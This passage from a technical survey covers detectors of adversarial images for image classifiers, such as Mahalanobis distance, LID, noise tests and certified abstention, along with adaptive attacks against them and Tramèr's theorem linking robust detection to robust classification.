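Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The classes share one matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, there are usually too few examples to estimate one for each class. With 512 features, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, while CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

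The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to class c, and the image's score, are

D_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

M(x) = −(the smallest D_c(x) over all classes)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more if normal images rarely vary in that direction. Suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. For a deviation of (a, b) from the class mean, the formula becomes

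D = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

The cat mean is at (0, 0) and the dog mean is at (5, 5). The detector rejects any image whose smallest D is above 6, a threshold that about 5% of normal cats would exceed.

| Image | Features | Ordinary distance to the cat mean | D for cat | D for dog | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.4 | 10.0 | accepted |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10.0 | 37.8 | rejected |

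B is the more typical of the two cats by Euclidean distance. But it is the more unusual by Mahalanobis distance, because its features deviate in opposite directions, which is rare for normal images.

The formula also shows why a classifier's own confidence is a poor warning sign. Multiplying it out gives

D_c = f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, which depends only on differences between classes. What remains has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier. But the cancelled term grows as an image gets farther from all the training data, so without it a classifier can be very confident about an image unlike any it was trained on.

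Lee and colleagues inferred from this match that a trained network's features might be roughly Gaussian. Other distributions lead to the same softmax formula, so the match doesn't prove this. Better evidence is that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the network's normal output.

The full detector repeats the calculation at several layers and adds up the scores, Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). A simple classifier trained on normal and abnormal examples sets the weights α_ℓ, so an uninformative layer gets a weight near zero. The detector also nudges each image before scoring it:

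x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

Applying an FGSM step to each image to raise its normality score separates normal images from abnormal ones more clearly. In a test with photographs of street numbers as the outliers and CIFAR-10 images as the normal data, the basic score caught 54.5% of the outliers at a 5% false positive rate. Adding the FGSM step raised this to 92.3%, and combining layers as well raised it to 96.4%.

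On CIFAR-10, again at a 5% false positive rate, the detector also caught 95.8% of adversarial images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. When Lee and colleagues set the weights using only FGSM images, the detector still detected three more complex attacks.

### Attacking the distance

Those attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can compute the same gradient that the nudge uses, and use it to make an adversarial image look normal. In the example, image B has features (1, −1) and a D of 10. According to the gradient, D falls fastest if the first feature decreases and the second increases by the same amount. Changing each by 0.3, to (0.7, −0.7), reduces D to 4.9, and the detector accepts the image. A real attacker changes pixels instead of features, and computes how to change them by backpropagating through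 the network.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, ran an attack of this kind against a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between features. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores as more abnormal than a random normal one, which is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the detector's AUROC was 0.55% and it accepted every adversarial image. The adversarial images nearly always scored as more normal than real photographs. On two other datasets, the detector accepted 97.0% and 99.7% of adversarial images. The full detector, which uses correlations and several layers, might be harder to evade, but an attacker can use the gradient of its score too.

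In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) consider every detector based on internal features vulnerable, because an attacker can search for inputs that cause harm while producing normal-looking internal activity. Their alternative varies the network's weights slightly and checks whether the loss on a new image rises and falls with the loss on trusted images. They describe their evidence on adversarial images as preliminary.

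### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), from *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), was the earlier method that caught 82.9% of the Carlini-Wagner images. LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours if the data lie on a flat sheet and eight times as many if they fill a solid, so the growth rate indicates how many dimensions the data occupy around that point.

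Like Feinman and colleagues, Ma and colleagues expected an attack to push an image off the thin surface where natural images lie, in this case into a region with many more dimensions. They estimate the dimensionality from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

For neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the LID estimate is 1.7. For distances 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it is 5.8, because most neighbours are near the outer edge, as they would be in a space with many dimensions. LID can therefore distinguish points that have the same density. In one illustration, a normal and an adversarial point had equal density scores and the same number of neighbours, but their LID estimates were 1.53 and 4.36, respectively.

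The detector computes LID at every layer and passes the values to a classifier trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images. Ma and colleagues called the detector a proof of concept. They ran the attacks with default settings and left stronger variants, such as higher-confidence attacks, for later work.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested some of those variants on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they varied the attack's confidence, and in another they used adversarial images made for a different network. Both experiments exposed limits of LID, which was ineffective on the transferred images. Neither attack required knowledge of the detector. In a 2026 experiment described below, an attack that targeted LID reduced its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 65.6%.

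### Noise tests and rejection at several layers

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) detects adversarial images by adding random noise to several copies of an image, running the network on each, and measuring how the gaps between the logits change. If an image of a dog has been altered so that the network classifies it as a cat, noise may disturb the alteration more than the dog's own features, so the "dog" logit rises relative to "cat". An unaltered image of a cat shouldn't show this pattern. Roth and colleagues reported that the same test could often recover the correct label, and they gave conditions under which detection is guaranteed to work.

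Those conditions didn't protect the test from an attacker who optimised against it. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) set out to bypass it within months, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it and twelve other defences. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that their attack combined PGD with a custom objective. It attributes the failure to the common misconception that a test which recognises some adversarial examples will recognise them all. An attacker can look for an altered image of a dog whose logits behave like those of a real cat image, with or without noise.

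Deep neural rejection attaches a classifier to each of several network layers and feeds those classifiers' outputs to a final classifier. Each class's score falls as an image's features move away from those of the class's training images, and the system rejects the image if no class scores above a threshold. Unlike LID, the method needs no adversarial examples for training. The paper that introduced it also proposed a detector-aware attack against it.

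The system's designers set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images and tested the system on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack lowered the score of the right class and raised that of the strongest wrong one. It left out the rejection class so that the search would end in a wrong answer the system accepted. The system rejected more images as the L2 budget grew from zero, since small changes left the features far from every class. With larger budgets, the attack moved the features into areas occupied by normal images, and the defence failed. Even so, the system was more accurate under attack than an undefended network and slightly better than a version that checked only the last layer instead of several.

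### Detectors from 2026

Adaptive tests are more common in recent work on detectors, but they differ so much that the headline figures are hard to compare.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images against a reference set of clean ones. It combines two statistics. One compares how widely the features spread within each set, and the other compares how the features vary when random noise is added to each image. A permutation test, like the one Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the false alarm rate at 5%.

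*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) detects adversarial images given to vision-language models, which take both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's features from a few active units out of a large set, here 64 out of 32,768. The method finds the 256 units that respond most strongly to adversarial images compared with clean ones, and rejects an image that activates too many of them.

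*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general text prompts about topics such as animals, vehicles and food. The method gives a small detector network 43 numbers that summarise the pattern of similarities and how it changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

A detector that uses one classifier's features stops working when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a third paper by the same pair, adapts the new classifier's features so that the detector can still be used. Reusing the detector directly gave an AUROC of 29.9%, worse than guessing. The method treats features from four layers as points in a graph, learns how the points relate, and trains a small adapter that makes the new classifier's features fit the old graph.

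*Learning to Verify* proposes signature-guided verification, which adds a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. The second network learns to give the original label to images that fool the classifier, are hard for the second network to classify, and produce internal activity, or a signature, similar to that of the wrong class. At test time, the system rejects an image if the second network assigns too little probability to the class the classifier predicted.

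| Detector | Data | Attacks | False positive rate | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | CIFAR-10, in batches | PGD, L∞ 4/255 | 5% of clean batches | detects 100% of batches of 10 | detects 82% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Two sets of everyday images, one medical set | Three attacks designed to transfer between models | 2% target | F1 of 97.3% on the same dataset, 94.4% on a new one | no result reported |
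| Response profiles | CIFAR-10, STL-10, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and two others | not fixed | AUROC 91.0% to 99.95% | AUROC 79.3% on CIFAR-10, 83.8% on STL-10 |
| Graph transfer | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN | Four L∞ attacks, 8/255 | not fixed | no result reported | AUROC 87.7%, 70.8% of decisions correct |
| Signature-guided verification | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN | Three L∞ attacks, 8/255, and an L2 attack, 3.0 | 5.1% to 5.6% | no result reported | accepts 51% to 58% of L∞ attacks and 38% to 96% of L2 attacks |

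(SVHN contains photographs of street numbers, STL-10 resembles CIFAR-10 but has larger pictures, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of rejected images that really were attacks.)

The sparse-autoencoder detector has the strongest results for single images, but the study didn't test it against attacks designed to evade it. Its false positive rate also depends on the data. When the developers chose the units and threshold using medical images and then tested the detector on everyday images, it caught all 100 images from one attack. But only 81.9% of the images it rejected were attacks, so it also rejected about 22 of the 100 clean images, 11 times the target rate.

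The attack used to test response profiles may have been too weak. In the same test, a Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 69.3% on CIFAR-10, whereas the attack in *Learning to Verify* reduced a similar detector's to 0.55%. The networks and detectors differed, which could also explain the gap. But if a stronger attack would have defeated the Mahalanobis detector in this test too, the 79.3% for response profiles is probably too high as well.

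The one-step FGSM reduced the graph detector's AUROC to 83.6%, while a 100-step attack reduced it only to 91.2%. A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is among Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. One possible reason for the result is that these attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The classifier's loss can keep rising long after its answer is wrong, so a long attack may mostly increase that loss instead of evading the detector. Metzen and colleagues had already found in 2017 that the balance between the two goals matters.

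Signature-guided verification has the most informative test, because it gives a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate and covers attacks that the training didn't include. Its detection depends on training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, the detector accepted 99.8% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 instead of 53.8%. The signatures made detection slightly worse, although they improved the second network's accuracy on clean images. The method is essentially an adversarially trained classifier used to check an ordinary one, and it has the usual weaknesses of adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 85.7% compared with 93.4%. It also learned to resist L∞ attacks but accepted about 95% of L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though the L2 budget of 3.0 allowed a larger total change than the L∞ budget.

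### Why a high AUROC can mislead

An AUROC is computed on a fixed set of adversarial images. If the attack that made them wasn't designed to evade the detector, the AUROC shows only how often those images happen to score as more unusual than clean images. An attacker who knows how the score is computed can search for adversarial images that score as normal.

Suppose a detector catches 96% of the images from a standard attack. If an attacker makes 100 adversarial versions of a photograph and each independently has a 4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. In practice the versions' chances of passing would not be independent, which makes trying many versions at random less effective. But a white-box attacker can use the gradient to change an image so that it passes.

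A detector with a respectable AUROC can also have a low detection rate in practice. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would reject half of all normal images. The signature-guided detector had an AUROC of 79.1% on CIFAR-10 under the PGD attack, but it caught only 38.8% of the adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate and 21.5% at 1%. Response profiles, with an AUROC of 79.3%, could therefore also miss most attacks at any threshold an operator would accept.

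Reporting each attack's results separately can also make a detector look better than it is. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack on each image, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far report their three L∞ attacks separately. If the attacks succeed on partly different images, an attacker who tries all three would get more than 58% of images past the detector.

### Where these detectors still help

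Many attackers don't know which detector they face or don't adapt to it, and the newer detectors work well against them even when the attack is unfamiliar. Response-profile detectors trained only on PGD images had AUROCs between 90.1% and 99.8% on four other attacks. These detectors can also catch natural outliers, which aren't optimised to evade them. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, Lee and colleagues' detector caught 90.9% of a set of unrelated photographs at a 5% false positive rate, twice as many as the best earlier method.

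Limiting queries helps if attackers can learn about the detector only by submitting images. In the example above, an attacker allowed five attempts would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one image past the detector, instead of 98%, and each rejection would give the operator a chance to notice the attack. The limit doesn't protect against an attacker who can copy the system and test images offline.

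Keeping a detector secret is less dependable. In 2017, attackers who knew only the type of detector evaded several detectors by training substitutes. Hiding the type as well should make a substitute harder to build. *Beware the Black-Box* raises the remaining question of whether attackers who don't know what the noise test is can still evade it by sending queries and watching the answers.

Testing images in batches changes the attacker's task the most, because the attacker has to make a whole group look normal. Under adaptive attack, Zhou and colleagues detected 19% of batches of ten with their spread statistic, 39% with their noise statistic, and 82% with the two combined.

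An attacker can respond by hiding a few adversarial images among many normal ones. When the attacker was unaware of the test, USAD detected 90% of 50-image batches that contained 20 adversarial images but only 35% of those that contained 10. An attacker who needs to get just one adversarial image through could hide it among many more normal ones. The test also responds to any change in the data, so even a harmless one, such as new lighting, could trigger an alarm.

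## The proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many of the detectors described so far failed for particular reasons, such as a quirk of MNIST or a score with a usable gradient. In a paper posted in 2021 and published in 2022, Tramèr gave a general reason to expect such failures. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within a budget ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. Since robust classifiers are hard to build, robust detectors should be too. However, the resulting classifier is far too slow to run.

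### Risk with and without rejection

The theorem concerns three error rates, or risks. Here d is the distance between two images, y is the correct label, and f is the system:

- Risk is the share of clean images x for which f(x) ≠ y. A rejection counts as an error.
- Robust risk at ε is the share of images for which some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y.
- Robust risk with detection at ε is the share of images for which f(x) ≠ y, or for which some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε gets a wrong label without being rejected.

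Suppose a detector mislabels 5 of 100 clean images and rejects another 5. It labels the other 90 correctly, but an attacker can alter 20 of those so that the detector accepts them with a wrong label. Its risk is 10% and its robust risk with detection is 30%, so its robust accuracy with detection is 70%.

### From a detector to a classifier

Take a detector with risk α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr's classifier handles an input x̂, which may or may not be altered, in three steps:

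1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

The theorem states that this classifier has a risk of at most α and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on an image x, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an image the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

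The search may find some other accepted input x′ first. This is where the triangle inequality comes in, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within ε of x, including x′. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, since it copies the detector's label whenever the detector accepts, and rejecting a clean image already counts as an error for the detector.

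As an example, suppose an image is a single number. The only clean cat is at 2 and the only clean dog is at 8. The detector labels everything up to 3 "cat" and everything from 7 upwards "dog", and rejects the values in between. It is robust at ε = 4, because a change of 4 can't take the cat as far as 7 or the dog as far as 3. The classifier searches within ε/2 = 2:

| Cat moved to | Size of change | Detector | Accepted values within 2 | Classifier |
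|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | cat | no search needed | cat |
| 4 | 2 | rejects | 2 to 3, all "cat" | cat |
| 5 | 3 | rejects | 3 ("cat") and 7 ("dog") | could be either |

The last change is larger than the guarantee allows. Halving the distance is unavoidable in this example. A detector that accepts only the exact values 2 and 8 is robust at any distance below 6, but no classifier can be robust at a distance of 3, because 5 is 3 away from both animals' values and can have only one label.

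Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct errors. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". One or two flipped bits always produce an invalid string, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But it can correct only one by choosing the nearest valid string. It would correctly read a "no" that arrives as 010, but would mistake a "no" that arrives as 011 for a "yes". In the analogy, a clean image is a valid string and the attack flips the bits.

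### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector for ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector checks every input within ε/2 of x̂ and rejects x̂ if the classifier gives any of them a different label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to a point x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ under a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier gives the right label, so the attack can't succeed.

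Tramèr states the converse for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point exists under L2 and L∞ if pixel values can be fractions. It may not exist if distance is the number of flipped bits, since no bit string is halfway between 000 and 001.

Unlike the first construction, this one reduces clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a boundary. Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Converted into a detector for 16/255, it would have a clean accuracy of at most 73.71% and would reject about 20% of all clean images even though the network labels them correctly.

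### Checking detectors against classifiers

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a detector's results are plausible, and illustrates this with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Reviewers would have been sceptical of it, because the best known figure without extra data was about 79%. The second is a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, which is harder to judge because there was no established detector to compare it with. By the theorem, the detector could be converted into a classifier as robust as the first, though that classifier might need much more computing time.

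The best classifiers have improved since then, but recent papers mostly report CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The record network's robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 73.71% and 93.68%, and linear interpolation gives about 84%. On that rough estimate, the imaginary detector would still imply a record, though by a smaller margin, which a network trained specifically for 4/255 might narrow further. The comparison is firmer at twice the budget, where a detector with more than 73.71% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier more robust at 8/255 than Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

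Tramèr argues that the classifier a detector implies is a reason to doubt the detector, even if nobody could run that classifier. He reasons that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no data beyond what the detector used. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues' success with purely synthetic training images weakens this argument a little, because it suggests that computation can partly substitute for new photographs. But their computation went into training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does all its extra computation after it receives an image.

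### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr then applied the check to 14 published detectors. Few papers reported robust risk with detection, so Tramèr usually estimated an upper limit from other figures:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + risk

For example, a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had a false positive rate of up to 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks, and had a clean error rate of 5%. These rates add up to at most 44%, so the detector's robust accuracy with detection was at least 56%. The implied accuracy is higher if this sum counts some images twice.

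The table shows seven of the results:

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
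| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues (noise test) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them, but the margins ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points. The largest margin came from Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST detector, tested with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace a 3 with a real image of an 8, which the detector must accept to work on clean images.

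A detector can pass the check without being robust. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two that passed, though Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it in 2020.

Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that such tests are a poor measure of worst-case robustness than that the reported detection rates were wrong. Tramèr also chose detectors whose results were easy to convert and left out papers that gave only an AUROC, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate of the rate among detectors in general.

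### A detector with a certificate

Certified detectors allow a cleaner comparison, because a stronger attack can't lower their certified accuracy. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a classifier with an extra "abstain" class and proved, image by image, that no change within the budget could produce a wrong label.

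The proof uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ is 0.5, x₂ is 0.2, and an attacker can change each by 0.1. The unit's normal output is 1.4. The attacker can shift it by at most (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5, so it stays between 0.9 and 1.9. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each logit:

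| Class | Clean logit | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (correct) | 3.5 | 1 to 5 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Abstain | 2.5 | 2.1 to 3 |

An ordinary certificate fails here because the "dog" score could drop to 1 while the "cat" score rises to 2. But the "abstain" score always exceeds the "cat" score, so the network can never answer "cat". It still labels the clean image "dog".

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe the training loss, which has three parts:

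L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural

L_natural is the ordinary loss on clean images, and L_robust is the worst-case loss for the correct label. L_abstain is also a worst-case loss, but for each altered image it uses the smaller of the losses for the correct label and for "abstain", so the network can lower it by classifying the image correctly or by abstaining. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

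On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector had a provable robust error of 63.63% at 8/255 and 67.92% at 16/255, or certified accuracy of about 36% and 32%. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. By the converse, this classifier implies a slow detector with the same accuracies at twice the perturbation size, 39% at 8/255 and 33% at 16/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector came within 3 percentage points of both figures and was fast enough to use, though its error on clean images was 55.6% and 66.37%, respectively.

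Tramèr takes this match as evidence that, with current techniques, detection lets a defence cover about twice the distance. The evidence is limited, since there are only two comparisons. Tramèr also concedes that the theorem means less for certified defences, because with unlimited computation one could certify any robust network by checking every allowed change.

Baharlouei and colleagues later improved the detector by giving it several abstain classes, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5 percentage points. A gain of that size at 8/255 would take the detector past the 39%, so the close match may partly reflect when the comparison was made. Adding classes wasn't enough on its own, because the network sent all the adversarial images to a few of them, so Baharlouei and colleagues also added a training term that spread the images more evenly.

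### Where the theorem does not apply

The search in step 2 is computationally infeasible in practice. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images. The search can stop at the first accepted image, and a gradient search might sometimes find one quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. An efficient robust detector could therefore exist even if no efficient robust classifier does. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, but the theorem doesn't show that detection is also hard for those tasks. Tramèr considers it implausible that this approach could produce an efficient version of the construction.

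The theorem also assumes that the detector withstands every change within the budget. A detector that catches one fixed attack doesn't meet this condition, however high its detection rate. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, found that even simple detectors caught AutoAttack images at 8/255 almost perfectly, but that other attacks with similar success against the classifier were much harder to detect. Detecting AutoAttack this well therefore implies no breakthrough in classification, and an operator shouldn't rely on such a detector because it may miss other attacks.

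The theorem also does not apply to patches, because the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, violates the triangle inequality. Suppose a detector withstands any single patch of 5 by 5 pixels. An attacker puts a patch in the top left corner, and the classifier's search changes another block in the bottom right. The resulting image differs from the original in two separate places, but the detector's guarantee covers changes in only one.

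### When rejecting an image has a cost

Robust risk with detection does not count rejecting an altered image as an error, even if the change is tiny. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a human may need to step in. One earlier defence had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less made it reject the image.

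Chen and colleagues count a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For problems with two classes, they proved that a system that rejects inputs within δε of a classifier's boundary has a robust error no higher than the classifier's own at distance

ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε , (1 − δ)ε )

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If only rejections of clean images count as errors, α is 0 and ε′ is ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. With a budget of 8/255, the classifier has to be robust at 4/255 in this case. If rejecting images changed by up to 4/255 is also an error, it has to be robust at 6/255. If every rejection is an error, it has to be robust at the full 8/255, and the reject option doesn't help. Chen and colleagues also showed that the bound can't be improved in general.

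Chen and colleagues built an approximate version by using PGD to search for a nearby input with a different label. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) had proposed a similar check, but they were the first to test it systematically with strong adaptive attacks. They searched only within about 1.4/255, so that the system would reject no more than about 5% of the clean images it classified correctly. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy with detection was 57.1%, compared with 50.0% for a similar network that rejected inputs when its confidence was low. The reject option helped, but by much less than doubling the budget might suggest.

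### Other theoretical results

Proven limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can be robust at ε, no detector with that accuracy can be robust at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but 2ε is what the theorem gives.)

Tsipras and colleagues' example of dogs and cats shows why the doubling occurs. Lowering a dog's weak features by 0.03 brings their average to about 0, so a classifier that relies on them does no better than chance. A detector can still reject the image, because clean averages are close to +0.03 or −0.03. Lowering the features by 0.06 gives the dog the average of a typical cat. A detector can then catch it only by rejecting images whose weak and strong features indicate different classes, which would also reject about 5% of clean images. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti,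 2021) similarly found that in two-class problems, greater robustness lowers normal performance, whatever rule decides when to abstain.

Rejection can help far more under a different threat model. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an image's features any distance, but only in a random direction. A classifier that must always answer has to divide the whole feature space among its classes, so at least one class gets no more than half of any large region. For nearly every image of that class, the attacker succeeds with a probability of almost one half. A system that answers only when a training example is close does much better, because a random line through a high-dimensional space rarely passes near an example of another class. This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem,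 which concerns attacks limited by distance, not by direction.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved an equivalence between detection and mitigation that needs no exhaustive search. In their model, the attacker sees a trained classifier and may submit any input. A detecting defender only flags suspicious inputs, while a mitigating defender must either give the right answer or flag the input. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender flags an input whenever the mitigating defender's answer differs from the original classifier's. This works because each input has only one right label, so two different answers can't both be correct.

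Gluch and Goldwasser's mitigating defender may still reject inputs, so their result doesn't provide an efficient classifier that always answers. The equivalence between detection and mitigation fails for generative tasks, where many answers may be right. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

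## Training a classifier to reject what it cannot classify

Most detectors are added to a network after it has been trained. Crecchi and colleagues criticise detectors that inspect several layers because the parts are trained separately, rather than together as a system that rejects images. A developer can instead train the classifier itself to be less confident on altered images. The system then rejects any image whose confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is below a threshold.

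Ordinary adversarial training is a poor basis for rejection because it teaches the network to assign high confidence to altered images. When Chen and colleagues added a confidence threshold to a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%, although the threshold rejected almost 10% of clean images.

### Labels that fade with distance

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed the labels that the network learns from. An unaltered dog keeps the label "dog". As the alteration δ grows, the label fades towards a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability:

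target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = ( 1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε) )^ρ

K is the number of classes, and ρ sets how fast the target approaches a uniform distribution as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10 and a budget ε of 0.03, just under 8/255. Suppose an attack changes a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, and the largest change to any pixel value is 0.003, a tenth of the budget. Then λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The target for "dog" is 0.35 + 0.65/10, or about 0.41, and each of the nine other classes gets 0.065.

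| Largest change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for "dog" | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The training attack also differs from the usual one in that it raises the highest probability among the wrong classes. The usual attack lowers the probability of the correct class, which may produce a low-confidence wrong answer that the threshold would reject. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels, so the network still learns to classify those with high confidence. The developer then sets the threshold using only clean images, so that it rejects at most 1% of those the network classifies correctly.

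Stutz and colleagues expected the low confidence to carry over to attacks that the training didn't include. An ordinary adversarially trained network is confident up to the edge of the perturbation budget, and its training doesn't determine what happens beyond. If a network's probabilities are already equal at the edge, nothing in its training pushes it to become confident again farther out. They checked this on MNIST by gradually blending a 2 into a 7. Their network's confidence dropped quickly and stayed low between the two digits, while the ordinary adversarially trained network was confident throughout.

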